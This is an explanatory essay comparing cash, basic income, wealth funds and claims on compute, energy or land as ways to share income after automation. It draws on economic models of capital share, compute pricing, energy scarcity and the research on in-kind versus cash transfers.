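# Claims on compute, energy and land as an alternative to cash after automation

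## What is a claim on resources, and how does it differ from money?

A resource claim is a person's legal right to a quantity or a share of compute, energy or land. Compute is the processing power of computer chips, measured in operations or in hours of use of a given chip. Interest in such claims comes from a worry that people who own little will lose their wages if machines come to do most paid work. Most proposals for replacing those wages would pay people money, but a few would give them a share of the resources the machines use. For example, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wondered whether everyone might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate, as TechSpot reported.

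### How wages spread income

Wages spread income because nearly everyone can sell their work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, trace this to everyone having exactly one brain. Skills differ, but within limits, and nobody can stockpile or inherit other people's capacity to work. Owners can, however, accumulate capital (everything productive besides labour) indefinitely and leave it to their children.

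In the United States, wealth is distributed much less equally than income, and publicly traded shares less equally still. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, gives 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

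How much this matters for incomes depends on the capital share, which is the share of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. Trammell points out that two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Concentrated ownership of capital would affect inequality much more if capital brought in nearly all of that income.

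Growiec and colleagues put the point as a formula. Let π be the capital share. Let V_K and V_H be the inequality in people's holdings of capital and of working ability (the variance of the logarithm of each), and let C be the covariance, which is high when the same people hold much of both. Leaving out income from AI software, overall inequality is then:

V = π² · V_K + (1 − π)² · V_H + 2π(1 − π) · C

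With π at 0.3, inequality in capital has a weight of 0.09 and working ability a weight of 0.49. As π approaches 1, every term except V_K disappears, and a person's position comes to depend only on what they own. Trammell estimates that if every kind of capital became equally productive, this alone would take the American income Gini to around 0.75.

The American labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, has been moving in this direction but remains far from the end point. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. The peak was 66.2%, in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The series covers nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of the economy, so the remaining 47% is not the national capital share.

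A falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise both average wages and inequality while lowering labour's share. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) proves that total labour income can hold up as the automated fraction of tasks approaches 1, provided that better technology or more capital raises the value of the remaining human work fast enough.

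In one scenario modelled in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18%, but households with low skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without it. They own almost no assets that gain from automation, and their wages are still exposed to it.

The proposals are mostly meant for a more extreme case, full automation. Here, the term means that machines can do every task the economy needs, so most people could not count on wages for income, though some might still earn money by working.

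### What each proposal would put in a citizen's hands

A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has permanently adopted one, though many have run trials.

Public services are in-kind transfers, which means people receive a good or service instead of the money to buy it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho of the research group Epoch AI describe "universal basic services" as a Nordic welfare state extended to food and housing. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean machines that can also do physical work.

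A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and citizens benefit through the state's use of the returns. Alaska pays its residents a dividend, while Norway spends the money on public services. Universal basic capital would instead give each person income-earning assets, usually company shares. In one version Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would have to transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would issue "supershares" to everyone equally.

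Resource claims attach to the inputs of production rather than to the companies that use them. A land claim could be title to a plot, and an energy claim could be a yearly ration of electricity. A compute allotment is a personal entitlement to compute or tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter and price AI use. Altman expects people to buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Tokens measure a model's output rather than the hardware behind it, so a million tokens from a small model may need far less compute than a million from a large one.

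A permit is a tradable licence, limited in number, to run a chip or robot or to use a unit of energy. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and others in which governments would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens in cash as a "Citizen's Dividend". A government could instead give the permits to citizens, who would then hold a claim that machine owners would have to buy from them.

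Taxing a resource is different from giving people a claim on it. Growiec and colleagues' survey includes land and energy as things to tax, with the revenue paid out as a basic income, so landowners keep their land and citizens receive money.

Such a tax is meant to capture rent, which in economics means income from owning something scarce, above what is needed to keep it in use. A field exists whether or not anyone pays for it, so most of what a tenant pays for bare land is rent. When the hourly price of a chip covers only the cost of building, housing and powering it, little of that price is rent. If scarcity leads users to bid the price above that cost, the excess is rent.

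### Four features of a claim

Two schemes called "universal basic compute" might have little in common. Four features describe a claim more exactly than its name does.

Claims differ in their unit. A claim can be for a sum of money, a fixed amount of a resource (a quantity claim, such as 100 chip-hours a year) or a fixed fraction of the whole supply (a share claim, such as one millionth of it). If the world's stock of chips doubles, someone with a share claim gets twice as many chip-hours, while someone with a quantity claim gets the same number as before, which is now half as large a fraction of the supply. For land the distinction hardly matters because the supply is nearly fixed, so ten acres will be about the same fraction of the country in fifty years.

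Claims also differ in whether the holder can sell them. A claim is inalienable if the law prevents the holder from selling, pledging or giving it away. Altman's slice of compute is the opposite, since people could resell it. Growiec and colleagues say that holdings of universal basic capital should not be transferable. The question arises even for cash, because a person could borrow against years of future payments. Trammell and Ho mention that a government might restrict such borrowing against a basic income, as American law already does for social security.

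Claims also differ in whether they carry control or only income. Voting shares, unlike non-voting shares, give their owner a say in what a company does. A landowner decides who may enter the land and what to build there. A person with chip-hours may be able to choose which program to run, but has no influence over the rest of the data centre.

Finally, someone has to act to honour the claim, and it matters who. Cash requires a legislature to keep voting for the payment and a treasury to keep raising the money. Chip-hours require data centre owners to run the citizen's job, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Land, by contrast, doesn't have to be delivered each year. Its owner mainly needs other people to stay off it, with a land registry and courts to back this up.

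### The same value in four forms

Suppose a government wants to give one citizen, Maria, something worth $2,740 a year. It could simply pay her that sum.

It could also credit her with a $68,500 stake in a public fund that pays out 4% a year, which comes to the same amount. Or it could give her 1,000 hours a year on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, which is about six weeks of one chip running day and night. The rental price in actual transactions was $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

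Trammell points out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If the house costs roughly $400,000, an acre costs about $1,000, and Maria can buy nearly 70 acres with $68,500. The land equals the fund stake only in sale price. Its income in a given year depends on how she uses it or what a tenant will pay.

| | Unit | Can Maria sell it? | Control | Who must act |
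|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money | She can spend each payment; the law may stop her borrowing against later ones | None over production | Legislature and treasury |
| Fund dividend | A share of the fund's payout, received as money | Usually not the stake itself | Only through her vote for the government that runs the fund | Fund managers, and the firms it owns |
| Chip-hours | Quantity | Depends on the terms | Over what she runs, within the provider's rules | Data-centre owners and their power suppliers |
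| Plot of land | Quantity, and in effect a share | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Over the plot | Courts and registry; others must keep off |

The four are equal only on the day of the gift. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A claim to 1,000 hours therefore rose in value from $1,700 to $2,350, while someone who had kept $1,700 in cash could rent only about 720 hours by the end. If the price had fallen, the person with cash would have come out ahead. Even on a single day, the value can be hard to determine. The median advertised price in mid-October 2026 was $3.53, well above the transaction price, and at that rate Maria's $2,740 would have bought only 776 hours.

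If Maria does nothing, her unspent cash stays in her account and the land is still there the next year, but she cannot save compute for later. Yang Chen (2026), reporting in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn on a plan to trade compute futures, noted that chip time cannot be stored like oil or gold, so the value of an idle hour is lost. If Maria has no use for her chip-hours, she has to find a buyer before they expire.

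### Ordering the proposals by control

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals along one of these features, control. They set aside how the state raises the money and how much it raises, and ask how far each scheme gives citizens control of the capital itself as well as the income from it. From least control to most, their order is:

- **Philanthropy.** The owners of the machines make a yearly transfer to everyone else, as a condition of cooperating with one another. Trammell and Ho include this to mark the end of the scale and know of nobody who proposes relying on it.
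- **Basic income.** Citizens control capital only by voting for governments that can tax and regulate the firms in their territory.
- **Sovereign wealth fund.** The state is now a shareholder as well as a lawmaker. It can vote its shares and collect dividends wherever a firm operates, including after the firm moves abroad.
- **Universal basic capital.** Citizens own the shares, vote them and receive the dividends without the state in between.
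- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each citizen owns particular equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct them, shut them down or even destroy them.

They care about control because a payment may be insecure once recipients have no labour to withhold. They concede that control also depends on voting rights and how they are used. A democratic fund that votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders would have, while universal basic capital with non-voting shares would give them less than the name suggests. Their only firm claim is that a fund or personal shares confer more control than a basic income does.

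Physical resources play little part in this scheme. Trammell and Ho mention farmland once, as something people could buy with their basic income if they wanted "more tangible control", and they mention machines in the kill-switch proposal. They do not discuss handing out compute or energy. Claims on compute, energy and land can all be placed on their scale, but where each claim falls depends on its terms.

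Title to land belongs towards the strong end of the scale, since the owner decides how to use the land and can shut others out. But that control covers only the land itself, and the scale measures control of the capital that produces most of the income. Maria's 70 acres give her no say over a data centre in another state, though she would have some if she owned the land under it.

A claim on compute could fall almost anywhere between basic income and public services at one end and a kill switch held by citizens at the other. An allotment of tokens is close to basic income and public services, because the company that runs the model decides which model it is, what it will refuse to do and whether the service continues. Hours on a chip that can run the citizen's own software give more freedom of use, but the operator can still cut off access. Only ownership of an identifiable chip, with a right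 and a practical means to disconnect it, would give the citizen a kill switch.

A ration of electricity resembles a claim on chip-hours in that the holder relies on someone else, here a grid operator, to deliver it. Energy permits would give citizens more power if the law barred data centres from drawing electricity without buying permits from them. Enough citizens acting together could then withhold their permits and leave machines idle. Electricity use is fairly easy to monitor because meters already record it, as Growiec and colleagues note in discussing energy taxes. But citizens would depend on the state to cut off anyone who ran machines without a permit.

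## What will be scarce when machines do the work?

A right to part of a resource is worth having only while the resource is scarce. Trammell describes a desert where a few people own all the oases and earn high incomes selling water. If they all dig new wells until the desert becomes a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks. Income from claims on compute could fall in the same way if the supply of chips grew faster than profitable uses for them.

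A resource's share of national income, the fraction of all income that goes to its owners, is therefore a better guide to what a claim on it will pay than the physical amount of the resource. That share is also the most that citizens could receive from the resource, even if they held every claim on it.

### Why hardware might earn almost everything

In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, producing anything takes physical capital (K) and cognitive input (S). Physical capital means every machine and building, including chips and robots. Cognitive input means the instructions that direct the machines, and it can come from people or from AI software. One version of the formula for output is:

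Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two inputs. A negative θ makes them complements, so extra instructions achieve little without machines to carry them out.

A second formula of the same kind combines human work and AI software into S. Its exponent is negative while AI is only a tool, because S then requires both. The exponent becomes positive under full automation, when AI can do every essential task alone.

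Setting α to ½ and θ to −1 makes the arithmetic easy, since hardware's share of income is then S ÷ (K + S). Here is what happens if hardware stays at 1 while cognitive input grows:

| Cognitive input | Output | Income of hardware owners | Income from cognitive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.62 (90%) | 0.18 (10%) |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.96 (99%) | 0.02 (1%) |

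Multiplying cognitive input by 99 does not quite double output, and the total paid for that input falls from 0.50 to 0.02. Doubling the hardware at that point would nearly double output again.

Growiec and colleagues expect the economy to move down this table because software can spread almost instantly to any hardware able to run it, while each chip and robot has to be built. Under full automation, physical capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero. If some essential tasks still need people, software's share still approaches zero, but people keep a substantial share because their work is then the scarce input.

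Before that, software's share could rise sharply until hardware runs short. How much it rose would depend on how much existing machinery AI could operate.

A claim on tokens would therefore lose value relative to a claim on hardware. The price of a token covers chip time, electricity and a charge for the AI model. In Growiec and colleagues' economic model, the charge for the AI model dwindles, and engineers also keep finding ways to produce a token with less chip time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, that the price per token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed grant of tokens worth $1,000 would sell for $5 a year later. The holder could still use the tokens but could no longer live on the money from selling them.

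Hardware's share approaches 1 only if cognitive input keeps outgrowing hardware without limit, but one of the paper's baseline assumptions is that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If they did, the economy would settle at some row of the table and software would keep a constant share.

The model also counts chips, robots, factories and everything else that people build as "hardware". It does not divide the income among them, so someone with a claim only on compute would be betting that chips stay the bottleneck. Much of the income would not be rent, because owners would have to spend it on replacing old machines and building new ones.

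### If AI companies keep their pricing power

Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with few competitors can charge more than that, and in Wossnig's simulation AI companies do so permanently.

The simulation follows 2,000 households through 600 periods as machines take over nearly all tasks. Robots work alongside routine workers, and AI compute alongside cognitive workers. The owner of the AI model charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that cognitive workers and compute add together. Once the economy matures, this fee is about 13% of output in every period. Hardware earns almost nothing after costs, because anyone can rent similar chips and investors keep adding more until the profit is gone.

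In such an economy, citizens would want a claim on the AI companies' revenue or shares. Wossnig finds that a 15% tax on robot income raises 1.5% of output, while a 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7%. The difference matters most in a country that imports its AI, because the licence fee goes abroad. If the foreign owner spends the fee on local assets, the owner ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. This is an extreme case, and the share falls to zero if the owner spends the whole fee on goods to take home.

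The 13% is close to being an assumption, because the cognitive side starts with half the weight in production and a quarter of that half is 12.5%. Wossnig calls the quarter illustrative and bases it loosely on estimates that American companies' average markup over cost rose from 21% in 1980 to about 61% in 2016, a finding other economists dispute. If AI companies' pricing power grew with automation, the fee would reach about a quarter of output, and nearly half if AI also took over a growing part of the economy. If competitors offered equally good models that anyone could download and run, the fee would shrink towards zero.

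The two papers disagree less about hardware than they appear to. Growiec and colleagues describe gross income, while Wossnig's near-zero figure is what owners keep after replacing their machines. Hardware could take in most of an economy's revenue and still leave its owners with little profit. A citizen who receives free chip-hours gets part of the gross income, but one who owns a chip has to pay to replace it.

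They do disagree about software, and the main question is whether a few companies can keep competitors out. Citizens with a stake in both hardware and software companies would not need to know the answer.

### Land and other things nobody can build

People can build more chips but not more land. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, show why this matters with a model in which machine labour (M) is a perfect substitute for human labour (H):

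Y = F(K, H + M)

Adding a machine lowers wages and raises the return on K, the other input to production. Apart from the new machine's own earnings, the owners of K gain exactly what labour loses. If K is ordinary capital, investors build more of it, and wages can recover. If K is land, nobody can add to it, so real wages fall and landowners absorb all the rents. Workers can lose even if production needs no scarce land, because richer people may outbid them for homes near city centres.

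Natural resources currently earn little, which weakens what otherwise looks like a strong case for claims on land. Trammell puts their share of global income at around 5%, much lower than in the distant past, with few signs of a recovery. If average income were $80,000, dividing all of that resource income equally would give each person $4,000 a year and leave nothing for the present owners. If output per person rose a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, each person would get $400,000 a year.

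Trammell expects the share to approach 100% eventually, once people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but it could stay low for a long time first. That makes land a poor source of income in the early years of automation, when people would be losing their wages, and a much better one in the distant future.

Postwar data give somewhat more support to the scarcity argument. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2016) found that housing accounts for the entire rise since 1948 in capital's share of income, after depreciation, in developed economies. The other sectors together contributed zero or slightly less. Housing income pays for buildings as well as land, so the finding does not show that land alone caused the rise.

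Automation would not make every plot of land more valuable. Trammell notes that most of an ordinary house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and expects both to matter less. A suburban lot is of little use to a robot factory, but open land that gets plenty of sun might become valuable.

### Could machines outbid people?

A more alarming possibility is that machine owners would pay so much for energy and land that other people could not afford to live. The argument for this starts from a hopeful claim in Smith's (2024) *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything.

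Smith illustrates comparative advantage by imagining an amount of compute that can produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 of medical care in the same time. It still makes sense to employ the doctor, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

Once machines can do a job, people can earn good wages at it only while compute is scarce and expensive. Growiec and colleagues note that workers whose jobs machines can fully automate will earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the work. Carl Shulman, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, estimates that an H100 chip performs about as much computation as a human brain. If software used that computation as well as the brain does, nobody would need to pay a person more than the chip's rental price, recently $2.74 an hour, plus the charge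 for the model. Compute would have to become much more expensive for that limit to allow good wages.

Energy is a different kind of constraint because people need it too. If energy were the only limit on AI, Smith warns, owners could profitably use more and more of it for compute and bid its price beyond what most people could afford. Horses lost out in this way when people found more profitable uses for the urban land and human care that horses needed, even though cars had not made them worse at pulling carts. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* applies the same reasoning to human work: a farmer produces very little without land, a tractor or seeds, so a machine that makes better use of those things can leave the farmer with nothing to work with.

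Rich buyers have outbid poorer people for necessities before. Smith cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and India in the late 1800s, where historians think growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions.

A rough calculation suggests that data centres could outbid households for electricity in a shortage. If an H100 and its cooling use one kilowatt and the chip rents for $2.74 an hour, it brings in $2.74 for each kilowatt-hour, while a household might pay 20 cents. The operator of a chip that is already installed could therefore pay several times the household price and still do better than by switching it off. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it makes up about 4% of the rental price, so even doubling the electricity price would hardly change the cost of compute.

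But most of the remaining 96% has to pay for the chip and the building, which limits how many chips anyone installs. Smith relies on this point. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little over the long run. Chipmaking therefore seems to present the main obstacles to producing compute, and it does not compete with households for what they need.

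High prices also encourage people to build power stations. If data centres grew faster than the electricity supply, household bills could rise for several years and then fall as new plants opened. That rise would hurt households, but it would not prove that machines could outbid people permanently. They could do so only if demand kept growing faster than supply even after investors had had time to respond.

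Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved, and in a later introduction to the essay he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a harder case, in which AI systems have no owners and act on their own behalf. They suggest giving people permanent rights to use energy, forbidding them to sell scarce resources such as land to the machines, or paying them an income that rises with the price of those resources. This income would be cash, and it would protect people as well as the other two measures as long as someone kept adjusting it to those prices.

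### How much energy there is to share

Shulman estimates how much energy each person could have if solar power grew close to the Earth's limits. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that gives 10^16 watts, or a little over a million watts for each of 8 billion people. Present energy use is a few thousand watts per person.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a body on about 100. With machines as efficient as biology, a million watts could power either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, employing one skilled worker around the clock for a year costs $876,000, so employing 50,000 would cost about $44 billion a year.

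This is not a forecast of anyone's income, because expert work would sell for far less than $100 an hour if every person on Earth could call on 50,000 tireless experts. The calculation also depends on hypothetical computers as efficient as the brain. If each H100 draws one kilowatt, a million watts would run about a thousand of them. An equal share of all the energy people use today would run only a few, with nothing left for heating or transport. Still, a thousand H100s per person is a great deal of compute, so an equal share of energy could be very valuable long before engineers match the brain's efficiency.

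The size of each person's share would depend on whether countries divided resources separately or together. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, and Australia and Canada have two or three, so dividing each country's land among its own citizens would leave differences of more than a thousandfold. Shulman points out that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that the final limit on energy use may be how much heat the Earth can shed. Governments could divide rights to emit heat by population, which would be far more equal than dividing land by country. Shulman also expects that much existing capital could lose value relative to natural resources or legal entitlements to them.

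### Cash, chip-hours and a share over ten years

Maria, the citizen in the earlier example, could receive $2,740 a year in cash, 1,000 hours a year on an H100, or the fraction of the world's compute that those hours represent today. The three options are worth the same at the start.

Suppose the supply of compute doubles every year. Growiec and colleagues cite a faster rate for the compute that goes into leading AI models, which doubles every six months. At that pace it would grow a millionfold in a decade. Suppose also that the price of a given amount of compute halves every two years, as in the version of Moore's law that Korinek and Stiglitz use. These are assumptions rather than a forecast, since compute can also become more expensive, as it did in the winter of 2025–26.

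| | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an H100-hour | $2.74 | $0.48 | $0.09 |
| Fixed cash | $2,740, buys 1,000 hours | $2,740, buys about 5,700 hours | $2,740, buys 32,000 hours |
| Fixed chip-hours | 1,000 hours, worth $2,740 | 1,000 hours, worth $484 | 1,000 hours, worth $86 |
| Fixed share of supply | 1,000 hours, worth $2,740 | 32,000 hours, worth $15,500 | 1,024,000 hours, worth $87,680 |

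A claim on a fixed quantity of compute loses 97% of its value, but a claim on a share of the supply gains value because supply grows 1,024-fold while the price falls only 32-fold. The world therefore spends 32 times as much on compute. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives a reason to expect something like this: as compute gets cheaper, people find so many new uses that total demand rises faster than the price falls. If the price instead fell 2,048-fold, faster than supply grew, Maria's share would be worth $1,370, half its original value.

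If supply only doubled over the decade and the price doubled too, cash would do worst, because $2,740 would buy 500 hours. Maria's 1,000 hours would be worth $5,480, and a share would be worth $10,960. A fixed quantity does better than a share only if the total supply shrinks, perhaps because a war cuts off chip deliveries.

Chip-hours therefore insure against expensive compute, which is the wrong risk for someone worried about losing a job. Under full automation the price of compute also limits wages, so Maria's fixed allotment would be worth most when she could still earn something and least when machines had driven her wages down.

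The law would also have to define the unit, because chips do not last. In Wossnig's simulation, AI compute loses 18% of its value each year, a rate that blends chips that become obsolete in two to three years with buildings that last for decades. At that rate, equipment bought today would retain about 14% of its value after ten years. A right to 1,000 hours on an H100 would soon be tied to an obsolete chip unless the law converted it into an equivalent amount of computation on newer ones. A right to 1,000 hours on the best chip available would provide more computation as chips improved, but not as their number grew.

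A share has a different difficulty because someone has to pay for the new chips. If citizens together had a right to 10% of all chip-hours, data centre owners would pay to build and run all the chips but could sell only 90% of their output. In a competitive market they would have to charge about 11% more to break even, so customers would buy less and owners would build less. Unlike a share of bare land, Maria's million hours depend on other people continuing to invest for ten years on those terms.

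## When does it matter whether people receive goods or cash?

Economists have spent decades comparing cash with in-kind transfers, such as government provision of food, fuel and housing. Their standard result is that if people can freely resell an allotment at the market price, it is worth its cash value to them, and they consume the same things as they would with cash. A claim on compute, energy or land can do better or worse than cash only if one of the conditions behind this result fails.

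### An electricity allotment

Suppose Maria's household receives 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, worth $100 at the market price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. She uses 800 kilowatt-hours, so she buys the other 300 for $60. If she received $100 in cash instead, she would pay $160 for all 800 and still spend $60 of her own money.

Her neighbour uses only 200 kilowatt-hours. He sells the other 300 for $60 and saves the $40 he used to spend on electricity, so he is also $100 better off. He has no reason to waste free power, because he can sell each kilowatt-hour he doesn't use for 20 cents.

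Now suppose the law forbids resale. This doesn't affect Maria, who would use more than 500 kilowatt-hours anyway. Her neighbour still saves $40, but he can use the rest only to heat his home more than he would have chosen to at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and he would rather have the cash. Gadenne and Singhal explain in *The Form of Transfers* (2024), a review of this research, that goods people cannot resell are worth as much to them as cash only up to the amount they would have bought with the cash.

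If resale is legal but difficult, the surplus is worth between the market price and what the holder can sell it for, as Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) note in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*. If the neighbour can sell his 300 spare kilowatt-hours only to a utility that pays 5 cents each, they could be worth as little as $15.

| What changes | Value of $100 in cash | Value of 500 kilowatt-hours |
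|---|---|---|
| Nothing: free resale at 20 cents | $100 | $100 |
| No resale; household would use 800 | $100 | $100 |
| No resale; household would use 200 | $100 | $40, plus whatever extra use is worth |
| No resale; household cannot use any | $100 | $0 |
| Free resale; price doubles to 40 cents | $100, which buys 250 kilowatt-hours | $200 |

A ban on resale often makes little difference because rations tend to be small. Gadenne and Singhal report that 93% of households would have eaten at least as much rice as India's subsidised quota anyway, and that the figure for a similar programme in Indonesia was 97%. These figures ignore quality, and the free or subsidised version is often worse than what people would buy.

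A claim meant to replace a wage would be much larger. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, replacing a wage of $40,000 a year would take 200,000 kilowatt-hours a year, about 20 times what Maria uses. She would have to sell nearly all of it to live, so the claim would in effect be a cash income that rises and falls with the price of electricity.

### Protection against price rises

If the electricity price doubles, Maria's monthly cost rises from $60 to $120 with the allotment, and to $220 with the cash. If the price halves, she pays $30 with the allotment, while the cash covers her whole bill with $20 to spare. The allotment works as insurance, since she gives up some of the benefit of low prices for protection against high ones.

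Whether this is a good trade depends on when she most needs money. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023) derive a test in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*. Goods provide useful insurance if an extra dollar tends to matter more to recipients when the price is high, that is, if the covariance between the price and the marginal utility of income is positive. This condition may fail even for food, because a family that grows rice to sell may be better off when rice is expensive.

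They applied the test to India, using surveys of more than 500,000 households over ten years. Nobody can directly measure how much an extra rupee matters to a family, so they looked at whether families were eating enough. When the market price of rice was 10% higher, the share of households that met minimum calorie requirements was 1.3 percentage points lower. Poorer households accounted for the whole effect, so by this test rations were better than cash for them.

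India's Public Distribution System, which sells rice and wheat below market price to nearly a billion people, seems to provide this insurance. States lowered ration prices and widened eligibility at different times between 2003 and 2012, so the researchers could estimate the rations' effects. Rations worth 100 rupees, about the average among recipients, raised the share of households meeting the calorie minimum by 10.7 percentage points. They also made calorie intake 68% less sensitive to the market price, and rations worth 147 rupees would have eliminated that sensitivity.

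In *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?*, Gadenne (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A government that cared only about efficiency would never set up ration shops, but one that cared about welfare might. The gains are largest for necessities with volatile prices.

Cash can provide the same protection if the payment rises with the price. Gadenne and colleagues treat such indexed payments as the ideal and rations as a substitute where governments cannot track local prices. Prices are hard to track for rice in Indian villages and much easier for electricity, at least in a country with meters and published tariffs. Their findings are therefore a stronger argument against fixed cash payments than against cash in general.

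### Sellers with market power

People who receive cash want to buy more, and a seller with few competitors may respond by raising prices. Goods brought in from outside meet some of that demand, so local sellers have less power to charge high prices.

Cunha and colleagues studied an experiment in which the Mexican government randomly assigned around 200 villages to three groups. In the first, poor households received a monthly box of food worth about 200 pesos ($20). In the second, they received a similar amount of cash, and in the third, they received nothing. Because 89% of households qualified, the programme was large enough to affect whole villages.

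The food boxes lowered local prices of the foods they contained by 3.7%, while cash had no detectable effect on prices. The difference lasted for as long as the researchers had data, up to 22 months. It came almost entirely from the less developed villages, which traded less with the outside world and had less competition among suppliers. In those villages, giving food instead of cash saved consumers an additional amount worth about 14% of the transfer, though this estimate is imprecise. Households that produced food to sell were worse off because of the lower prices.

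A single company might similarly supply all the electricity in Maria's town. If the government built a power station and gave each household 500 kilowatt-hours from it, the company would sell less and might have to cut its price. If the government instead bought that electricity from the company, supply would not increase. Gadenne and Singhal call the second arrangement a voucher and use "in-kind transfer" only for programmes that increase local supply.

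Extra supply does not always lower prices. When public pharmacies opened in Chile, private ones raised their prices, apparently because they could focus on customers who would pay for better quality.

### Getting a scarce good to those who need it

A market may give more of a scarce good to people who need it more, but it also gives more to people with higher incomes. An equal ration ignores both needs and incomes. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, Weitzman (1977) works out whether it is worse to favor people with higher incomes or to ignore differences in need.

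Suppose there are 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per household. Ideally, the half of households with greater need would get 500 each and the other half would get 300. Each half contains equal numbers of rich and poor households. At the market price, rich households buy 150 more than they would with an average income, and poor households buy 150 less.

Under the market, a poor household with high needs gets 350 and a rich one with low needs gets 450. Every household is 150 away from its ideal amount. An equal ration of 400 does better because it leaves each household only 100 away. If income changed purchases by only 50, the market would leave each household 50 away and do better than the ration.

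Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of the market over rationing is:

δ = V(ε) − B² · p² · V(λ)

V(ε) is the variance of needs across people, and V(λ) is the variance in how much an extra dollar matters to them, which reflects income inequality. p is the price at which demand equals supply, and B measures how strongly demand responds to price. Rationing does better when differences in income affect demand more than differences in need do. A high price also favours rationing, because what people can buy then depends more on their income.

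Full automation could therefore strengthen the case for rations, since incomes might be extremely unequal. But a generous basic income would narrow the differences and weaken the case. Weitzman also leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which he warns could matter more than anything in the model. For example, if a government sold the electricity and divided the proceeds equally, poorer households could afford to buy more.

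Allowing people to sell their rations makes both buyers and sellers better off by their own judgement, but Weitzman points out that these sales do not ensure the people who need the good most get more of it. A poor household with high needs may sell because it needs the money even more. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants people to have electricity or something of equal value.

James Tobin, a Keynesian economist, wanted governments to provide both cash and goods. Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, describes a programme that would give poor people cash through a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as earnings rise, and distribute goods essential to life equally and outside the market. In a 1970 paper, Tobin argued for limiting inequality in particular goods. Weitzman mentions basic food, shelter, medical care, education and legal aid as goods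 that societies often treat this way.

Tobin also stressed that the choice between prices and quotas can depend on how much supply responds to price. If high prices would soon lead companies to build more power stations, a ration that suppresses those prices could prolong the shortage. This objection to rationing is weaker if supply cannot grow, as with land, or if the ration covers only part of the market.

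### What cash does well

Cash is usually cheaper to deliver than goods. Gadenne and Singhal cite a study of four programmes in which delivering cash cost between a quarter and a half as much as delivering goods. The gap is not always large. In Indonesia's rice programme, for example, administration took only about 4% of the budget.

Governments often give goods because they don't trust people to spend money well. Currie and Gahvari, in *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, consider this paternalism one of the leading explanations for in-kind programmes. The Mexican experiment gives little support to that distrust. Cunha, in *Testing Paternalism*, found that households given cash ate food as nutritious as those given food boxes did, and that their children were no different in height, weight or sickness.

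Recipients do not always prefer cash. In a survey of 1,200 rural Indian households that Gadenne and Singhal cite, two-thirds preferred food, and many of these worried that money would disappear quickly. Familiarity may explain part of this. In an experiment in Ecuador, most people who received cash, food or vouchers wanted to keep receiving the same thing.

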